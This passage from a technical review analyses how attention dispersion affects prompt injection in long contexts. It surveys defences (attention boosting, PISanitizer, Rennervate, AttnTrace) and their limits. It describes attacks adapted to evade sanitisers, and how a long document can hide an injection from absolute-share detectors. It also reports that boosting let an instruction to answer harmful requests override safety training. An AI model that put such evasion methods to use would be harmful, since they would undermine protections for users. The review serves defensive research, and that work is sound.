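None of these tests reaches the lengths at which dispersion should be strongest. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, studied contexts of up to about a million tokens, but with harmless documents instead of injections. They trained a 600-million-parameter model to read a collection of documents and output the code number of the one that answered a question. They used collections of 256 documents in training and up to 10,000 in testing.

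As the collection grew, the correct document's share of the attention output in layer 19 fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The total size of that output barely changed, so contributions from other documents had replaced the correct one's. On questions from MS MARCO, a dataset of web searches, the model chose the correct document 95.8% of the time with about 45,000 tokens of documents, 18.8% with 5,000 documents and 0.2% with 10,000 documents. Some attention heads still gave the correct document the highest logit more often than the model chose it, though they also became less reliable.

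The design removes two of the difficulties in the injection tests. Each document's tokens attend only to that document, so adding others can't change their keys. The model also numbers positions in every document from the same starting point and gives the question a fixed position, so a larger collection doesn't put the correct document further away. However, the lengths are far beyond those in training, and Gollapudi and colleagues found that the model handled collections only up to about ten times as long as its training context.

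The share formula can account for much of the fall. If the share of the output is treated as a share of attention, a change from 0.91 to 0.01 lowers the log-odds by 6.9. If the two values come from collections of 500 and 10,000 documents, the twentyfold increase in competitors explains only 3.0 of this drop. But close competitors, the documents chosen to resemble the correct answer, increased roughly a hundredfold, from an average of about 0.25 per question in the smaller collection to 24 in the full one. If they received most of the remaining attention, their increase would explain about 4.6. The other 2.3 could come from changes in the query, which takes in information from all the documents in lower layers.

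Gollapudi and colleagues then scaled the logits with the logarithm of the collection's size and limited attention to selected documents. Together these changes raised accuracy at 10,000 documents from 0.2% to 20.0%, nearly the same as a conventional search model trained on the same data (20.2%). This is evidence that dispersion was a cause of the failure. An injection in a million-token context might lose influence in the same way, but so might the instruction it competes with. The task was also different, since the model had to find one document among close competitors rather than choose between two commands.

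### Context hijacking without softmax

A theory of a related problem, context hijacking, makes a different prediction about length. In context hijacking, true statements in a prompt lead a model to a wrong answer. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies this in linear transformers, a simplified kind without softmax. The model must label a final item, and the prompt contains correctly labelled items that resemble it but have the opposite label. The analysis relates robustness to the number of layers, the length of the training prompts and the number of hijacking examples. Deeper models resist better because their layers act like a series of smaller, more precise learning steps.

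A simple derivation shows how this can happen. A layer of linear attention can carry out one step of gradient descent, a method that adjusts a prediction to fit examples. Suppose the model's initial score for the final item is +1, where a positive score is correct, and h hijacking examples with the same vector of length one have the label −1. If L layers together take a total step of size η, the final score is

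score = 2·(1 − ηh/L)^L − 1

With one layer, the score becomes negative when ηh exceeds 0.5. With ten layers, the threshold is 0.67, so it takes about a third more hijacking examples to make the score negative. Each layer corrects only the remaining error, which shrinks as the score approaches −1. Training on longer prompts could also make the model harder to hijack, because it would need a smaller η to keep the sum over many examples from growing too large.

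In this derivation, unrelated examples don't affect the score if their vectors are at right angles to the final item's. Adding more of them doesn't weaken the hijacking, because linear attention doesn't divide a fixed total among the tokens. Filler does weaken it if the layers average over all the examples instead of adding them up, so the effect of context length depends on how the model normalises its attention.

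The theory's result about layers doesn't apply directly to prompt injection either. Its model has no softmax, so there are no attention shares to capture, and its hijacking examples are facts rather than commands. Llama 70B followed fewer injections than Llama 3B on the short Inj-SQuAD passages, but the models differ in size and training as well as number of layers.

### What a clean experiment would record

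For undefended models and texts of up to a few thousand words, the evidence favours the ratio explanation over the simplest form of the absolute-share explanation. The paired passages are the strongest evidence, because they keep the question fixed and include attacks with success rates well below 100%. The support is indirect, because neither benchmark measured how attention was divided between the instruction and the injection. The consistent rise on Llama 70B and the fall in four of the five comparisons on Qwen also suggest that longer text changed the logits, which the simplest form of the ratio explanation rules out. Neither benchmark tested rescaling separately.

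A better experiment would start with injections that succeed about half the time and compare the effects of adding neutral text before the instruction, between it and the injection, and after both. Adding text before both leaves their distances from the answer unchanged but can alter their keys. Fixing the position numbers and processing the filler separately, as in the million-token study, would prevent most of these side effects. Researchers could then restore normal positions and see how much the result changed. They would need to keep the kind of document and the number of instructions constant, and start with lengths well within the model's training range.

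For every prompt, researchers should record the logits and attention shares of the instruction, the injection, the filler and any sink, separately for each head. They should also record whether the model obeyed the injection and whether it completed the user's task, and repeat the task without an injection at each length. If injection success rises and falls with the injection's total share even when its ratio to the instruction stays constant, that supports the absolute-share explanation. If success stays the same while both shares fall, that supports the ratio explanation. Researchers should choose the relevant heads using separate prompts, because otherwise they could pick heads that happen to fit either explanation.

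Such a test would need more trials than most of these studies used. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 50% to 40% requires about 385 independent prompts at each length, though pairing the prompts can reduce that number. Liu and colleagues used 100 documents of each type, and Rashidi used 20 tasks at each depth.

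## Defences that act on attention

The ratio of the injection's attention share to the instruction's depends on the difference between their logits. Anyone who can modify a model's attention layers can change that difference by adding a constant to the instruction's logits. Other defences use the attention weights to find and remove injected text, without changing the logits.

### Adding a bias to the instruction's logits

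Suppose a head adds a constant B to the logit of every token in the trusted instruction. This multiplies the instruction's total weight by exp(B), and the softmax formula gives

injection's share / instruction's share = (k/m)·exp(Δ_inj − Δ_ins − B)

A bias of B raises the instruction's log-odds against the injection by B at any context length. In the earlier example of a 50-token instruction and a 20-token injection, the injection had 2.96 times the instruction's share of attention. A bias of log 2.96, or 1.08, makes the two shares equal, and a bias of 3.28 gives the instruction nine times as much attention as the injection. The table shows each group's share without a bias and with B = 3.28.

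| Filler tokens | Instruction's share | Injection's share | Filler's share | B that gives the instruction half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25.0% → 89.8% | 73.8% → 10.0% | 1.2% → 0.2% | 1.10 |
| 10,000 | 22.5% → 88.5% | 66.4% → 9.8% | 11.1% → 1.6% | 1.24 |
| 100,000 | 11.2% → 77.1% | 33.2% → 8.6% | 55.6% → 14.4% | 2.07 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.9% → 33.6% | 5.5% → 3.7% | 92.6% → 62.6% | 3.96 |

A fixed bias therefore controls relative capture at every context length, but attention still disperses over the filler as the context grows. Once the filler outweighs the injection, the bias has to grow roughly as log n to keep half of the attention on the instruction.

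The bias also takes attention from the filler, which includes the document the user asked about. If the instruction had a share f of the attention before the bias, a bias of B divides every other token's share by 1 + (exp(B) − 1)·f. That factor is 7.4 with 1,000 filler tokens and 1.5 with a million. The document loses the most attention when the context is short, because f is already large.

A bias in every layer also changes the vectors that later layers receive, so the shift in those layers can differ from B.

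### The theory behind instruction boosting

In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) apply this bias in every head and layer. They justify the method, InstABoost, with an abstract model of attention called Logicbreaks. In that model, the context is a list of rules of the form "if these facts hold, add those facts", and attention selects the rules whose conditions currently hold. Some rules come from the instruction and the others compete with them.

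The model assumes that all applicable rules have a logit of 0 and all other rules have logits at or below −λ. Each rule then adds its conclusion to the current facts, weighted by its attention share times a constant μ. The bias must be smaller than λ, because otherwise an instruction rule whose conditions don't hold could draw as much attention as one that applies.

If p instruction rules and q competing rules apply, each instruction rule gets a share of about exp(B)/[p·exp(B) + q] and each competing rule gets about 1/[p·exp(B) + q]. Guardieiro and colleagues prove that to erase a true fact or force in an unsupported one, a competing rule needs a strength proportional to that denominator. The bias therefore raises the required strength by a factor of

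[p·exp(B) + q] / (p + q)

This is the same factor by which the bias reduced the filler's share above, with f = p/(p + q). At B = 3, the factor is 10.5 when half of the applicable rules belong to the instruction, but 1.19 when 1% do. Guardieiro and colleagues point out that the model's own output keeps adding competing rules, so the factor approaches 1 in a long generation. Dilution also weakens the protection against a third kind of failure, in which a competing rule cancels an instruction rule, though the bound is different.

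The theory sets a second limit on B, because useful facts in the user's text are competing rules too and take effect only if their share of attention stays large enough. The proof requires μ/[p·exp(B) + q] to be at least ⅔ plus a small error term. The largest B that meets this condition falls as q grows, so a longer document allows less boosting. Real transformers have no known λ or μ, and Guardieiro and colleagues chose the boost strength by trial on separate validation data.

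They first tested the theory on a small model trained to apply such rules. With a larger bias, an attacker had to repeat a disruptive passage more often to erase a fact or suppress a rule. Accuracy without an attack fell only from 99.6% to 99.3% at B = 2.5.

### Boosting in a language model

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B on 15 tasks, such as answering with a given emotion, adopting a persona or avoiding toxic language. Guardieiro and colleagues limited the bias to B = 3.0, which multiplies the instruction's weight by 20. They compared InstABoost with two earlier methods, PASTA and SpotLight. PASTA multiplies the weight of everything except the instruction by 0.01 in selected heads, which is equivalent to a bias of 4.6 on the instruction. SpotLight adjusts the bias for each query to raise the instruction's share of attention to a target. The table gives average success rates.

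| Type of task | Instruction alone | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 86.0% | 88.5% | 79.0% | 92.5% |
| Emotion | 69.3% | 82.3% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Answering harmful requests | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 59.4% |
| Factual questions | 62.5% | 56.0% | 58.0% | 62.5% |
| Less toxic text | 64.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |

InstABoost clearly helped with personas and emotions, had no effect on factual questions, and made no significant difference to toxicity. On a second model, Gemma 7B, it raised the success rate on one persona task from 38% to 84% and left another almost unchanged (36% and 34%).

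The third row shows a risk of using boosting as a defence. The instruction in that row was to comply with harmful requests, and the bias helped it override the model's safety training. The 59.4% may overstate real compliance, since one of the published example answers states a harmful intention without giving any help. Even so, the bias strengthens whatever text occupies the boosted positions, so it would also strengthen an attacker's text that reached the system prompt.

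Output quality fell moderately. A language model rated fluency from 0 to 2, and the average over the six emotion tasks was 1.76 with the instruction alone, 1.74 with InstABoost and 1.42 with SpotLight. On the sadness task, InstABoost lowered fluency from 1.82 to 1.48. Answers became slightly less relevant to the question as the bias grew. With SpotLight, relevance fell steeply. At a high setting, a model asked to define art wrote only about feeling sad.

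SpotLight adds a bias of log(target share/current share) to raise the instruction's attention to a fixed share of the total. The bias grows with context length because filler tokens lower the instruction's current share. In the worked example with a target of 30%, the bias is 0.18 with 1,000 filler tokens and 2.78 with a million. With these biases, the injection would still get about 2.5 times as much attention as the instruction in the short context, while the instruction would get 5.4 times as much as the injection in the long one. An absolute target can therefore leave the injection with more attention than the instruction when the instruction seems to have plenty. The formula also undershoots its target, because raising the instruction's weight also raises the softmax total. From a share of 2%, the instruction reaches 23% instead of 30%.

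None of the 15 tasks was a prompt injection, so the case for boosting as a defence against injections rests on the softmax algebra and the abstract model. Boosting still needs to be tested on prompts where an attacker's instruction conflicts with the user's.

### Finding and removing injected text

A sanitiser removes suspicious text before the main model reads it. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PISanitizer*, built one for long documents on an unusual idea. They give the document to a separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, and tell it to do anything the document says. If the document contains an instruction, the model should attend to it strongly. The procedure then has six steps:

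1. The model generates a single token, and the sanitiser records how much attention that token gives to each token in the document.
2. For each document token, it averages the attention over the heads in each layer and keeps the highest layer average.
3. It smooths these scores over a window of nine tokens, or five in short texts.
4. It finds peaks of at least 0.005 and groups those that lie within about ten tokens of each other.
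5. If the highest unsmoothed score in the strongest group exceeds 0.01, it deletes that group of tokens.
6. It repeats the process until it deletes nothing, up to five times.

The grouping matters because an injection is usually a run of neighbouring tokens. When Geng and colleagues instead deleted tokens individually, removing every one above a cut-off of 0.01, the score on clean multi-document questions fell from 0.59 to 0.54. Raising the cut-off to 0.05 restored the score, but 16% of attacks succeeded.

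The full method was tested on six long-document tasks with 100 samples each. The table shows results for the strongest attack, which optimised the injected text through an automated search with access to the main model's weights. Scores are on each task's own scale, with a maximum of 1.

| Task | Attack success | Score without attack | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a research paper | 96% → 2% | 0.32 | 0.12 → 0.28 |
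| Questions across several documents | 96% → 2% | 0.59 | 0.12 → 0.56 |
| Summary of a government report | 100% → 0% | 0.34 | 0.02 → 0.34 |
| Summary of several news stories | 100% → 0% | 0.28 | 0.03 → 0.28 |
| Code completion | 82% → 0% | 0.42 | 0.10 → 0.38 |
| Finding a passage | 94% → 0% | 1.00 | 0.05 → 0.97 |

On clean documents the sanitiser deleted 0.81 tokens on average, and the task scores didn't change. Across the attacks, it deleted 90% of the injected tokens, and 80% of the tokens it deleted were injected. The injected tokens it missed were evidently too fragmentary to work as instructions.

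The main model can be closed, because the sanitiser uses only the attention of its own model. A simpler attack made GPT-5 follow the injection in 68% of the code tasks without sanitising and in none with it. The injections that worked on GPT-5 therefore also drew attention in the sanitiser's much smaller model. This may not hold for an instruction that only the stronger model understands.

Geng and colleagues argue that the method puts attackers in a dilemma, since the better an injection works, the more attention it attracts. They tried six attacks adapted to the defence. Some repeated the injection, broke it up or addressed the sanitising instruction directly, and others searched automatically for text that drew little attention. The attacks succeeded 35% to 82% of the time without the defence and 0% to 4% of the time with it. In one of the searches, making the model obey conflicted with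 keeping attention low, which supports their argument. But that search ran for at most 500 steps, and its failure doesn't prove that no text can do both.

### Classifying each token by the attention it receives

*Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents Rennervate, a defence that applies a trained classifier, rather than hand-set cut-offs, to the main model's attention. For each token in the external text, Rennervate collects the attention that token receives from up to the first 32 tokens of the model's answer, in every head of every layer.

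To classify a token, the classifier combines these numbers first across the answer tokens and then across the heads, using learned weights that favour the more informative tokens and heads. At each step it computes a weighted average and a weighted standard deviation, which measures how much the attention varies. A small network turns the result into a score for "injected" or "clean". The defence averages the scores over five neighbouring tokens and raises an alarm if more than five tokens in a row are classified as injected. It can then delete the tokens it has marked.

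Zhong and colleagues trained the classifier on a new dataset of 110,000 prompts, 10,000 of them clean, and tested it on another 10,000, half clean and half injected. The injections were simple questions with known answers, such as the name of the first month, so the model's answer showed whether it had obeyed. On five open-weight models with six to eight billion parameters, Rennervate wrongly flagged 0.46% to 2.42% of clean prompts and missed 0.30% to 1.82% of injected ones. Deleting the injected text reduced the attack success rate from 61–86% to at most 0.2%.

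Even a low false-alarm rate can be a burden when attacks are rare. On Llama 3, Rennervate flagged 0.84% of clean prompts and missed 0.42% of attacks. If one document in 1,000 contained an injection, only about 11% of Rennervate's alarms would be real.

Accuracy on combinations of tasks that weren't in the training data ranged from 80% to 100%, depending on the model and the tasks. Zhong and colleagues also report that the defence withstood adaptive attackers with and without access to the model's internals. A judge preferred answers based on cleaned text to answers based on the original harmless text in 44% to 47% of cases, where 50% would mean no loss.

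Rennervate reads attention from the answer, so the model has already begun to respond to the injection when the check runs. An agent would have to delay its actions until the check finished.

### Tracing an output to the text that caused it

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) addresses how to find the passage responsible for a suspicious output after an attack. The obvious method, averaging the attention from the output tokens to each passage, fails in two ways.

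Averaging attention over all the tokens in a passage can hide an influential passage, because only a few of its tokens draw much attention. Suppose five tokens in a 100-token injection each get 1% of the attention and the other 95 get almost none. The injection averages about 0.05%, less than an uninfluential passage whose tokens each get 0.06%. AttnTrace therefore averages only the highest-scoring tokens in each passage. With the top five, the injection scores 1% and the uninfluential passage 0.06%.

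The second problem arises when several passages push the model towards the same output and divide the attention among themselves. AttnTrace draws random subsets of the passages, scores each subset separately and averages the results. The benefit follows from a short derivation. If r equally strong passages take nearly all the attention, each gets 1/r in the full context. If a subset includes each passage with probability q, a strong passage's average share in the subsets that contain it is

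[1 − (1 − q)^r] / (r·q)

For five such passages and q = 0.4, this is 46% instead of 20%.

On multi-document questions, 95% of the passages that AttnTrace identified were malicious, and it found 95% of the malicious passages. Both figures were 80% for TracLLM, an earlier method that removes parts of the context and measures how the output probability changes. AttnTrace took about 10 seconds per case, compared with more than 100 for TracLLM. Wang and colleagues also designed an optimised attack against AttnTrace and report that the method was robust to it.

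AttnTrace ranks passages by influence but doesn't determine whether any of them is malicious. On a clean document, the most influential passage is probably the one that contains the answer, so a detector's false alarm can lead AttnTrace to delete it. In tests by Geng and colleagues, combining AttnTrace with Attention Tracker, which flagged every clean document, lowered the score on clean multi-document questions from 0.59 to 0.40. With Prompt-Guard, which rarely raised an alarm, 56% of attacks succeeded.

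### How length shifts a detector's cut-off

Attention Tracker raised these false alarms in all six of Geng and colleagues' long-document tasks, because harmless text lowers its focus score.

A cut-off on the attention share of individual tokens drifts the other way. Suppose 20 injected tokens have an advantage of Δ over n equal ordinary tokens. Each gets a share of exp(Δ)/[20·exp(Δ) + n], which exceeds 1% when

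Δ > log(n/80)

| Ordinary tokens (n) | Δ needed to pass a 1% cut-off | Share of each injected token at Δ = 6 | Ratio to an ordinary token at Δ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 4.4% | 403 |
| 8,000 | 4.6 | 2.5% | 403 |
| 128,000 | 7.4 | 0.3% | 403 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.4 | 0.04% | 403 |

The injection with Δ = 6 falls below the cut-off at about 32,000 tokens, although it keeps the same advantage over the instruction. This weakens the attacker's dilemma. If success depends on the ratio to the instruction while detection depends on absolute share, a long document can hide an injection without making it less effective. The opposite error occurs in a very short text. With 50 equally weighted tokens, each harmless token gets 2% of the attention and exceeds the cut-off.

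PISanitizer uses a 1% cut-off, but its results so far show no loss of protection as documents get longer. Attack success after sanitising was 1% for documents of up to 4,000 words, 2% for 4,000 to 8,000 words and 1% for longer ones. The figures for the shortest group exactly match those for the whole multi-document task, which may be a copying error. Taking the highest layer average probably helps, because it selects a layer where the injection's attention share is far above the cut-off, and a strong attention sink would slow the fall in that share as the text grows. Rennervate's classifier also takes attention shares as input, so if trained on short texts it could miss injections in much longer ones.

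A detector could instead divide each token's attention share by that of a typical token in the same head, as the LongGuard measurements did, so that its cut-off applies to the logit advantage. False alarms would still increase with length, because a longer text contains more harmless tokens with unusually high logits. If ordinary logits are normal with a standard deviation of 1, a cut-off 4 above the average would flag about 0.03 harmless tokens in a text of 1,000 tokens and about 4 in one of 128,000. Raising the cut-off in proportion to √(2 log n) would roughly offset this, and would add far less than the log n of the absolute rule. Requiring several high tokens in a row, as Rennervate does, would also reduce false alarms.

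### Shortlists

A system can avoid long contexts by keeping only the most relevant passages. In the equal-logit formula, cutting the competing tokens from n to n′ raises the log-odds of an injection that remains by log(n/n′). In the worked example, cutting the filler from 100,000 tokens to 2,000 raises the injection's share from 33% to 73% and the instruction's from 11% to 25%, while the ratio between them stays at 2.96.

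Whether this helps the attacker depends on which kind of capture drives the model's behaviour. The danger is greatest when the shortlist selects passages by attention, because a strong injection is then among the passages most likely to be kept. The same effect is useful for detection. Wang and colleagues use AttnTrace to select the most influential passages and give only those to a detector, which improved two detectors, Attention Tracker and DataSentinel, on long contexts. If a system passed the shortlist straight to the answering model, any injection in it would make up a larger share of the context and go unchecked.

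### Access, cost and lost information

Boosting and Rennervate require access to the main model's attention layers, so if the model is closed, only its provider could use them. PISanitizer and AttnTrace can use an open-weight model as a substitute, assuming that both models react to the same text.

Attention weights also take up memory. Fast implementations of attention avoid storing the full matrix, which has about 16 billion entries for one head and 128,000 tokens, or 33 gigabytes at two bytes each. PISanitizer needs only the row for one output token from each head, which is about 0.26 gigabytes at that length for a model with 1,024 heads. Sanitising took about 1.8 seconds for documents of several thousand tokens. Rennervate uses 32 answer tokens, so it would need about 8.4 gigabytes for the same model at 128,000 tokens. AttnTrace needs a row for every output token in each subset of the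 context, though the subsets are shorter than the full context.

Deleting text can also remove something the task needs. On the agent benchmark AgentDojo, PISanitizer reduced attack success against GPT-4o from 48% to 3%, but when there was no attack, it also lowered the share of tasks completed from 82% to 71%. Geng and colleagues found that 11 of the 13 affected cases contained legitimate instructions, such as a bill that gives the account to pay. The attention pattern alone can't distinguish such a bill from a fraudulent one, and Geng and colleagues suggest asking a person to confirm sensitive actions. PISanitizer also isn't designed to remove false statements that contain no instruction, such as a sentence that recommends a malicious software package, even though they can change the answer.
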